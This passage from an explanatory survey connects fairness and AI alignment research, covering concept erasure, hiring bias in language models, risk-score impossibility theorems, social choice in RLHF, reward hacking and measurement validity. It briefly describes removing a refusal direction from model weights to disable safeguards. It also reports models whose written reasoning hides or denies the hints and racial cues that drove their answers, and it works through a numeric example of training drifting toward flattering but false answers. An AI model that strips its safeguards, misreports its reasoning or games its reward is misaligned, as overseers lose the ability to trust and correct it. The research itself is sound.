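The LEACE guarantee covers only linear predictors trained with the usual kinds of loss. In the small example, the second number is still −1 or 1 in group 0 and −3 or 3 in group 1, so checking whether it is more than 2 away from zero identifies every person's group. Even a cut-off at 2, chosen by hand, sorts three of the four kinds of people correctly.

Ravfogel and colleagues found the same problem in word embeddings. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100 to 49.3 percent, but a small neural network still reached 85 percent. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear, so they may use information that a linear test misses. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation, unless we know in detail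 how the data were generated.

Hiding an attribute in the whole population also conflicts with hiding it among people with the same outcome. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) study X-ray representations that are shared so hospitals can detect a collapsed lung. The representations should not reveal whether a patient has a chest tube, but chest tubes are much more common among patients with a collapsed lung.

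Suppose the average representation depends only on the diagnosis: m₁ for patients with a collapsed lung and m₀ for the rest, with or without a tube. If p₁ is the share of patients with a tube who have the condition, and p₀ the share among those without one, the averages for the two groups of patients differ by

(p₁ − p₀)(m₁ − m₀).

LEACE makes this difference zero. When the tube and the diagnosis are associated, the difference can be zero only if m₁ = m₀, which would remove all linear information about the diagnosis. An eraser that keeps some of that information must therefore leave the tube linearly detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Demographic parity and equalized odds conflict for the same reason.

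He and colleagues confirmed that chest tubes remained detectable within each diagnosis after LEACE. Their version instead equalizes the means within each diagnosis, and it recovered most of the accuracy that linear predictors had lost with LEACE. It does not hide what can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis itself.

The same conflict may explain why the gap between men and women rose again, from 0.084 to 0.158, when Belrose's team retrained the profession classifier on the erased biography data. LEACE had equalized men's and women's averages over all professions, but not within individual professions such as nursing or surgery.

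### From gender to refusal

Alignment researchers use similar edits to find out what a behaviour depends on. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) removed a single direction from chat models' activations, which stopped the models from refusing requests. This suggests that anyone with access to a model's weights could remove some safeguards.

Thomas Marshall, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose later refined the method by moving the activation's component along a direction to a chosen target instead of setting it to zero. Zero may be far from the component's normal value, so setting it there can disrupt the model. Belrose had also led the work on LEACE, so the two lines of research share a researcher. But alignment researchers also had a separate tradition of steering, in which they add a direction to a model's activations to encourage a behaviour. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the version of steering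 that removes a direction is a special case of LEACE, where the data have zero mean and the same variance in every direction.

### Back to hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025) brought this refined edit back to fairness research in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked language models whether to interview job applicants, using real information technology résumés and changing only the names to suggest a different race or gender. Every prompt also included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

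The four open models in the study showed gaps of less than 2 percentage points between Black and white applicants when given a simple prompt. The researchers then added a real company's name, its location and text about its culture from its careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. Across all models and settings, gaps by race or gender reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female applicants. With the Meta careers page, this pattern persisted after the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity.

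Their remedy takes the difference between a model's average activations for two groups, rescales it, and turns it into a direction u of length 1. It then changes each activation v to

v − (v·u − b)u,

where b is halfway between the two groups' averages along u. If those averages are 2 and 6, every activation gets the value 4 along that direction. The researchers did this for race and gender together, in every layer and at every word.

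The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The researchers had found the directions using short, artificial scenarios, but the edit also worked on very different material. It also reduced bias that removing names from résumés would not have prevented, where the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than half a point for two of the models but by 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so the researchers could not try it on the commercial models, which had shown similar bias. They also tested only two races and two genders, on models from 2025 or earlier.

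### Does stated reasoning reveal bias?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and alignment researchers hope to detect bad behaviour by reading it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether this reasoning gives the real causes of an answer, using BBQ, the benchmark of social stereotypes. They added weak evidence about the two people in a question, then swapped the evidence between them. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer. But models sometimes chose the stereotyped person both times and justified the choice with different details, without mentioning the stereotype.

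This method uses a counterfactual fairness test to check a model's explanation. The researcher changes one fact to see whether it influences the answer and, if it does, checks whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin's team also added hints that pointed to a particular answer, and found that models followed them without saying so. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which models trained to reason at length denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers.

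The hiring study found the same omission in a more realistic setting. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations of three commercial models that had shown bias and found no mention of race or gender. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason before answering. On 63 résumés where its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, its reasoning never mentioned either.

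Writing out reasoning sometimes changed the models' decisions. When the prompt included Meta's company details, the commercial models favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no, but showed no measurable bias if they wrote out their reasoning first. The bias returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint, because an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others accurately. For example, the skills a model cites may have affected its decision about an applicant. But the omitted influence is the one that matters to someone checking for discrimination, and it was revealed by swapping the names, not by reading the explanations.

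## What happens when one system must serve groups that differ?

Groups can differ in how often an outcome occurs or in what their members want. Fairness researchers faced the first kind of difference when they compared risk scores for Black and white defendants, and alignment researchers face the second whenever they train one reward model on the judgements of people who disagree. Swapping the names on a résumé tests whether a model treats otherwise identical applicants alike, but it can't show how a system should treat groups that differ in these ways.

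### Equal precision or equal error rates

In 2016, ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the rating meant the same thing for both groups, because about the same share of high-risk defendants in each went on to reoffend. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) showed that both findings can be true, because when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that is equally precise for each group will have different error rates for them.

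Let p be the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. Precision is the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders rated low risk, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders rated high risk. Then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR).

Reoffenders with a high-risk rating make up p(1 − FNR) of the group. Precision determines how many non-reoffenders share that rating with them, and dividing by 1 − p turns this number into a rate. Here are two groups of 1,000 people, both with a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2:

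| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| High risk, reoffend | 400 | 160 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The earlier admissions example used the same arithmetic but held the error rates equal and let precision differ. In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, equal precision and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

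Chouldechova also calculated how such a gap affects time served. If a high-risk rating adds two years to a sentence, non-reoffenders in the first group of the table serve an average of 3.6 months (0.15 × 2 years) longer than those in the second.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They wanted the scores to be calibrated in each group. They also wanted people who have the outcome to get the same average score, x, in both groups, and people who don't have it to get the same average score, y. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = px + (1 − p)y, or

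(1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

If x = 0.7, a base rate of 0.5 requires y = 0.3, while a base rate of 0.2 requires y = 0.075. The same x and y can satisfy the equation for two different base rates only if x = 1 and y = 0, which means perfect prediction. Approximately satisfying all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to human judges as well as algorithms, and it still holds if the scores are partly random.

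### One reward model for people who disagree

RLHF treats disagreement between raters as noise around one correct judgement. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that it is really a hidden form of voting, and that developers should choose the voting rule on purpose. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, shows how much depends on this choice. In their example, 23 people rank three options, which could be three answers to a prompt:

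| Number of people | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

- The Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second. C gets 25 points, B gets 24 and A gets 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs looks at majorities, which here form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. It drops the narrowest victory, which leaves B first, then C, then A.

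*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard reward training ranks answers as the Borda count does, assuming unlimited data and a reward model that can give any answer any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer against a randomly drawn rival equals the true win rate over all raters. Answers that win more often therefore get higher scores, and C comes first. In this sense the reward model is calibrated for the raters as a whole, though its predictions may be wrong for every group among them.

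The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Adding a near-copy of an answer can also change the winner. Suppose the sample includes a paraphrase of B, and people are evenly split between the two versions. Each version now has 35.5 points and C has 35, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone must decide which answers count as close.

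Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because the same parameters produce all the scores. Luise Ge and colleagues (2024) proved that a reward model which scores answers by a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every rater prefers the first. The model is trained to fit all the comparisons as well as possible overall, and it may get that pair wrong in order to fit others better.

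Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does not use a reward model. It finds a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each answer, that no other lottery would beat on average in a majority vote. For the 23 people, this lottery gives B with probability 7/11, A with probability 3/11, and C, which RLHF ranks first, with probability 1/11.

### Impossibility theorems from ethics

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can turn every set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking while meeting three conditions: it respects unanimous preferences, it compares two options using only people's rankings of those two, and it doesn't make one person a dictator. The Borda count violates the second condition, since adding the paraphrase of B changed the order of B and C.

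Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thought Arrow's conditions might not apply to AI systems. He worried more about population ethics, which concerns choices that affect how many people exist and how well they live. An AI system that allocates medical resources may have to make such choices. The simplest theorem he discusses, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, uses four principles:

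- Quality: some population of very happy, equally well-off people is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living.
- Addition: making everyone happier while adding people whose lives are worth living does not make a population worse.
- Inequality aversion: if enough people are at the bottom, an equal population of the same size, with welfare slightly above the bottom, is at least as good.
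- Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and happier than everyone in the other, the happier one is better.

The argument starts with the very happy population. Making its members happier still and adding a huge number of lives barely worth living gives a population that is no worse, by the second principle. Spreading welfare equally at a level just above the bottom is again no worse, by the third. Raising everybody's welfare slightly, while keeping it very low, is an improvement. The final population is therefore better than the first, which contradicts the quality principle.

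Learning values from people doesn't avoid the contradiction if the system still ranks every outcome. Eckersley proposes leaving some comparisons uncertain and proves that at least two in such a cycle must be, because if only one were uncertain, the others would settle it. The system could instead assign probabilities to possible rankings. Each ranking violates at least one of the n principles in a cycle, so the principles' probabilities of being violated add up to at least 1, and at least one of those probabilities is 1/n or more. For the four principles above, that is at least 25 percent.

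Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower others, but he does not prove it.

He mentions the theorems of Kleinberg and Chouldechova as fairness research's own impossibility results. The resemblance is mostly verbal:

| Theorem | What conflicts | Ways out |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Calibration and equal average scores among people with the same outcome | Perfect prediction or equal base rates |
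| Arrow | Conditions on combining rankings | Drop a condition or use the strength of preferences |
| Arrhenius | Principles for comparing populations | Drop a principle or leave some comparisons uncertain |

Better data can ease the conflict over risk scores, because more accurate predictions leave less room for unequal errors, but no data about people's lives would reconcile Arrhenius's principles. Eckersley's remedy does not help with risk scores, because the fairness theorem still applies when the scores are randomized.

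### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer someone prefers, but not how strongly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utity can be lost as a result. They assume that each person's utility u for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and that the person picks answer x over answer y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means that people more reliably pick the answer they like better. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained model's average utility.

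Suppose β = 5 and 20 percent of people value answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority picks a over another answer 99 percent of the time and the majority does so 38 percent of the time, so a wins about half its comparisons overall. Comparisons between any two of the other answers are also even. The data therefore don't distinguish a from the other answers, even though its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08.

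If each person makes one comparison, no method can find a except by luck. With many answers to choose from, every method therefore risks a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is about 2.5 when β = 5. Gölz and colleagues prove that NLHF never does worse than this, given enough data.

A second comparison from each person would help in this example. If a person's choices are independent given their utilities, a has a 31 percent chance of winning both of its comparisons judged by the same person, while any other answer has a 25 percent chance. But neither RLHF nor NLHF records who made each comparison, and Gölz and colleagues show that the same lower bound applies to both methods however many comparisons each person makes.

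This loss of information mathematically resembles the one in the fairness problem. In the earlier music course example, a predictor without gender as an input couldn't adjust for a test that was biased against women. Likewise, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons can't distinguish a few people with strong preferences from many with weak ones. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives a formula for how a person's feedback affects overall welfare under this kind of training. The formula multiplies how far the person's preference departs from the model's prediction by how much the question matters to welfare. Pooling therefore does the most harm where the training data misrepresent people on questions that are important to them.

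RLHF can do much worse than the lower bound. Suppose that β = 10 and that 4,999 of every 5,000 people value answer c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The remaining person values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Answer b wins 0.0245 percent of its comparisons with c, and a wins 0.0223 percent. If nearly all the data are comparisons with c, the reward model ranks b above a.

This does no harm if the trained model can give answer c. But if the original model almost never produces c, and training must keep the new model close to the original, the choice is between a and b. RLHF then favors b, although the average utility of a is 500 times as high. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β.

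In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the original model produces. If the two match and developers cap extreme rewards, distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Disagreement alone therefore does not make distortion grow exponentially, and developers can reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of answers from the model they are about to train.

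### Training for the worst-off group

A low average loss can hide a high loss for a minority. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over models, max over groups g, of L_g,

where L_g is the average loss on group g. During training, the algorithm keeps raising the weight on groups that are doing badly. These weights play much the same part as the prices in the Lagrangian method.

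*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) applies the same idea to reward, training a language model to maximize the lowest average reward of any group. In a small test where a majority and a minority wanted different things, the trained model satisfied both by writing text that was positive and concise. However, the groups' reward scores share no zero point unless developers set one, so adding a constant to one group's scores could change which group counts as worst off.

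Group robust preference optimization, which Shyam Sundhar Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, minimizes the largest training loss on any group's preferences. (It shares an abbreviation with the GRPO method described earlier but is unrelated.) Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out a weakness in this objective. Suppose members of one group disagree so much that its loss can't fall below 0.6, while another group's loss could be as low as 0.1. A model that gives both groups a loss of 0.6 is optimal, even if it could greatly reduce the second group's loss without raising the first group's.

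### Multicalibration

Comparing each group with what is achievable for that group avoids this problem. Fairness researchers had already developed guarantees that hold for many overlapping groups at once. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, requires a predicted probability to be accurate within every group in a chosen collection. For each group S and score v,

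|P(Y = 1 | score = v, S) − v| ≤ α,

apart from a small fraction of each group, where α is the permitted error.

Ordinary calibration by race and by gender does not guarantee calibration for combinations of the two. Suppose a bank gives everyone a 50 percent chance of repaying a loan. In four equally large groups, 30 percent of Black women, 70 percent of Black men, 70 percent of white women and 30 percent of white men repay. The score matches the overall repayment rate for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, but it is off by 20 percentage points for every combination of race and gender.

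A simple algorithm can repair such a score. It finds a group and a score at which the average outcome is too far from the prediction, shifts the prediction to that average, and repeats. Correcting the score for Black women from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces their average squared error by 0.04, or 0.01 over the whole population. Every correction reduces the total error, so the process must end. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration can be achieved for any collection of large groups, with a predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. But the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still applies to a multicalibrated score, so groups with different base rates will generally have different error rates.

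*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies the requirement to language models' confidence in their answers, where the groups can be kinds of question instead of kinds of people. When a model reports 80 percent confidence, it may be right 80 percent of the time overall but 95 percent of the time in history and only 65 percent in arithmetic, which is the figure a user with an arithmetic question needs.

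The groups can also be defined by how confident a human decision-maker is. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that multicalibration over such groups makes an AI's confidence "aligned" with the person's: when both are more confident of an outcome, the outcome is at least as likely, up to a small error. In the user study reported in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025), a multicalibration algorithm reduced the average departure from this condition by a third and the largest by almost half. The method is useful, but it aligns confidence rather than an AI system's aims, so its only link to alignment research is the word "alignment".

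### Carrying group guarantees into RLHF

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth's paper makes a more substantial connection, with a clear transfer from fairness research to alignment research. Aaron Roth is a fairness theorist who helped develop guarantees for overlapping groups, and the paper adapts an algorithm he co-designed to provide them. It cites the work on multicalibration but uses a related method, multigroup learning, in which one predictor must do nearly as well on each group as the best predictor for that group.

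Their algorithm, GLHF, gives different users different lotteries over a fixed set of answers:

1. Each group has its own lottery and a weight.
2. When a user arrives, the algorithm mixes the lotteries of all the groups the user belongs to.
3. The user compares two answers. Each of the user's groups shifts its lottery towards the winner, and gains weight if its lottery looks better than the mixture.
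4. The final policy averages the policies from all the rounds.

Training a separate policy for every combination of 10 overlapping groups could require 1,024 policies, many with hardly any data. GLHF learns a single policy for all the groups. With enough data, this policy achieves the distortion bound of Gölz and colleagues in every group at once, with each group's distortion measured against the best single lottery for that group. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though it also grows as the smallest group shrinks. If nearly everyone in a group shares a favourite answer that the policy is free to give, the group's distortion approaches 1, which means almost no loss.

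The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. The algorithm saw only one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers used other people's ratings to measure the results. A second test used ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", which a language model produced while playing people of different ages and backgrounds. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group:

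| | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without group information | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| NLHF | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, NLHF raised average satisfaction but served its worst-off group less well than random choice did. GLHF had the lowest distortion in every group. In these comparisons the higher-rated option always won, a case in which the theoretical bound is infinite. With noisier comparisons (β = 4), GLHF's worst-group distortion for coffee was 1.09, far below the theoretical bound of 2.07 for unlimited data.

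Both tests had only a few fixed options, whereas a chatbot can write any number of different answers. The researchers also chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the same ratings, and some of those groups had unusual preferences, which makes group information more likely to help. If group membership doesn't help predict what people want, no algorithm can improve on the bound. The guarantee covers only groups that developers name in advance and whose members the system can identify, so a chatbot that used the coffee study's groups would need to know each user's age and gender.

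## How do both fields handle targets that measure the wrong thing or change what they measure?

Multicalibration and similar guarantees compare a model's output with a recorded outcome. They give no protection if the record measures the wrong thing for some groups, or if people respond to the model in ways that change the outcome.

### Predicting cost instead of need

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex conditions extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The health system automatically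 identified for enrolment patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider whether others above the 55th would benefit.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

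The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted patients' medical costs for the coming year about equally well for Black and white patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understates how sick Black patients are. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and competing demands from work, to lower trust in the health system, and to doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients.

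A fairness check that used only the cost data would have missed this. The scores were roughly calibrated for cost, and by Ashurst and colleagues' measure, a predictor that reproduces the gap in its labels introduces no unfairness. Their remedy, giving the predictor the sensitive attribute, could have made things worse by lowering the predicted costs of Black patients relative to equally sick white patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients such an algorithm selects.

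To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new predictors that differed only in what they predicted. The table describes the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
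| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training procedure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the distorted cost label from only 1,024 patients, so developers may be able to compare labels before building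 a full model.

### How optimization spoils a good proxy

In alignment terms, the health algorithm had a misspecified objective, because it was good at a different task from the one its users cared about. Reward hacking also begins with an imperfect target, but in that case training shifts the model towards outputs that score too highly on the target.

Here is a simple model with invented numbers. A chatbot gives three kinds of answer, and only the good ones have any value to the user:

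| Answer | Reward score r | Value V | Share before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Good | 1 | 1 | 49% |
| Flattering but false | 2 | 0 | 1% |

Flattering answers are so rare that the correlation between score and value is 0.92. RLHF penalizes drifting from the original model, so the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A weaker penalty means a larger β.

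| β | Average score | Good answers | Flattering answers | Correlation of score and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 49% | 1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 70% | 4% | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 78% | 12% | −0.04 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 47% | 52% | −0.93 |

The average score keeps rising, while the share of good answers rises and then falls. The turning point follows from a general formula for policies of this kind:

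dE[V]/dβ = Cov(r, V),

where the covariance is over the answers of the current model. More optimization helps for as long as the score and the value go together in what the model now produces, and does harm once they don't. A test on the original model's answers can't reveal when that will happen. Economists know the general pattern as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies a real version of this sequence, and gives conditions that connect preference data to a tilted reward and then to a drift in the model's behaviour.

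The health algorithm could only rank existing patients, so it never reached the later rows of such a table. The 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted costs still had 10.5 percent of all active chronic conditions, so cost remained a useful guide to need. The algorithm did harm by overlooking other patients. That also explains why changing the label once helped so much. In RLHF, developers can correct the reward model too, but further training will then favour whatever errors remain.

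Better labels can still help a chatbot. *RLHS* (2025) argues that raters usually judge an answer before they know its consequences, so their ratings can reward misleading reassurance. Its method simulates what happens after the user acts on the answer and collects feedback on that outcome. The resulting models served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. However, an AI model simulates the outcomes, so its errors carry over into the labels.

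### Testing a measure before relying on it

Social scientists have long used methods for measuring things that can't be observed directly, such as intelligence or socioeconomic status. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought these methods into fairness research in *Measurement and Fairness*. They distinguish a construct, the concept someone wants to measure, from its operationalization, the procedure that produces the numbers. They argue that many of the harms studied in fairness research come from a mismatch between the two.

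A measure is reliable if similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience whose official effectiveness score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 in a single year. Validity is a matter of degree, and they divide it into seven aspects:

| Aspect of construct validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? |
| Content | Does the procedure capture the whole construct and nothing else? |
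| Convergent | Do the results agree with established measures of the same construct? |
| Discriminant | Do they also track something they should not? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that the procedure did not use? |
| Hypothesis | Do they support substantive hypotheses about the construct? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use them? |

Cost is a poor measure of medical need. It has weak content validity because it reflects access to care as well as health. Black Americans have worse health on average but made up only 18 percent of the selected patients, which suggests poor discriminant validity. Predictive validity was also poor, because Black and white patients with the same predicted cost differed in health.

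*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that such tests would not have helped, because cost would have passed a conventional validity check as a well-measured indicator of healthcare use. That is true if the construct is use, but if it is need, the check has to compare cost with health separately for each group, since the two are highly correlated overall. Validity theory helps evaluators ask the right questions, but they will still approve a bad label if they name the wrong construct or look only at averages.

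Jacobs and Wallach also treat fairness as a contested construct, and argue that people who disagree over formulas often disagree about what fairness means. The dispute over COMPAS's precision and error rates fits this description. Both sides also used new arrests to measure reoffending, but arrests omit undetected crimes and include people who did nothing wrong. Comparing COMPAS with another tool that predicts arrests would give false reassurance, because both tools would share this flaw.

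Researchers later applied the framework to evaluating AI systems in general. In *Position* (2025), Wallach, Desai and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those social scientists face. Hanna Wallach co-wrote both papers, and Alexandra Chouldechova, whose theorem explained the COMPAS dispute, co-wrote the second. An earlier version, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), sets out four levels: a broad background concept, a precise "systematized" concept, the measurement instruments, and the individual measurements. According to that version, machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the broad concept to an instrument.

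Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested reward models for flattery, and their test shows why the missing level matters. Their background concept was sycophancy, and their instrument was a check for the phrase "Yes, you are right." But the users in their questions had suggested the right answer. If sycophancy means agreeing with people when they are wrong, the test measured only how readily a model picks up a stock phrase. The test is still useful for studying spurious correlations, but it is weak evidence about flattery.

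Two later papers apply the framework to tools that alignment researchers use. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies Jacobs and Wallach's categories to language models that judge other models' answers. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which also cites Jacobs and Wallach, studies how validity problems compound across the stages of an automated pipeline for evaluating AI agents. The framework clearly passed from fairness research to alignment research, though fairness researchers had themselves taken the theory from psychology, education and political science.

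### People who adapt to a rule

Even a valid measure can become less valid once people know how an institution uses it. For example, if a health system allocates places by the number of recorded chronic conditions, a hospital that wants more places has a reason to record more diagnoses.

Moritz Hardt and colleagues gave this problem a mathematical form in *Strategic Classification* (2015). In their game, a Jury publishes a classifier f. A Contestant with features x then changes them to x′, choosing the x′ that maximizes

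f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of the change. The Jury wants f(x′) to match the person's true label, which the change does not affect.

Suppose a university wants to admit everyone whose unaided test score would be at least 60. A coaching course adds up to 10 points without teaching anything useful, and costs less than a place is worth. If the university sets the cut-off at 60, applicants with unaided scores between 50 and 60 take the course and get in. If it anticipates this and sets the cut-off at 70, it admits exactly the people it wanted, but those with unaided scores between 60 and 70 must pay for coaching.

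The solution stops working if coaching costs one group more. If members of that group can afford only 5 extra points, those with unaided scores between 60 and 65 miss the cut-off of 70, although the university wanted to admit them. The rule applies the same cut-off to everyone, but it excludes these qualified applicants because coaching costs them more.

With one score and a simple cost function, the university can work out its best rule by hand. For general cost functions, *Strategic Classification* proves that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, even when the Jury knows everyone's true label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for the more modest aim of finding a rule that no small change would improve.

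### Predictions that change what they predict

Juan Perdomo, Hardt and colleagues generalized the problem in 2020 under the name performative prediction. In their framework, using a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data D(θ). As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains, the framework assumes that the data shift smoothly with the model, instead of describing what each person wants. The average loss after deployment, called the performative risk, is

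PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest possible performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produces itself:

Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ Risk(θ′, D(θ)) for every θ′.

Suppose a bank predicts the same probability of default, θ, for all its borrowers. The bank charges more interest when θ is higher, which makes repayment harder, so the actual default rate is 0.2 + 0.6θ. The bank begins by predicting no defaults, then each year predicts the rate it saw the year before.

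| Year | Predicted rate | Actual rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% | 0.200 |
| 2 | 20% | 32% | 0.232 |
| 3 | 32% | 39% | 0.244 |
| 4 | 39% | 44% | 0.248 |
| Eventually | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |

Each prediction is the best fit to the previous year's data, and the process settles at 50 percent, where prediction and outcome agree. This stable point is also the worst possible prediction, because the average squared error of a prediction θ is 0.2 + 0.2θ − 0.2θ², which is highest at θ = 0.5. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model produces never give a reason to change it.

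Retraining converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss is well behaved enough. In the bank's case, each year removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to that point. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that stable points can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum, and that retraining can even converge to the point of highest risk, as it does for the bank. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still gives reasons to aim for stability. Stable points are optimal under some conditions, a developer can check for stability using current data, and ordinary retraining often reaches a stable point.

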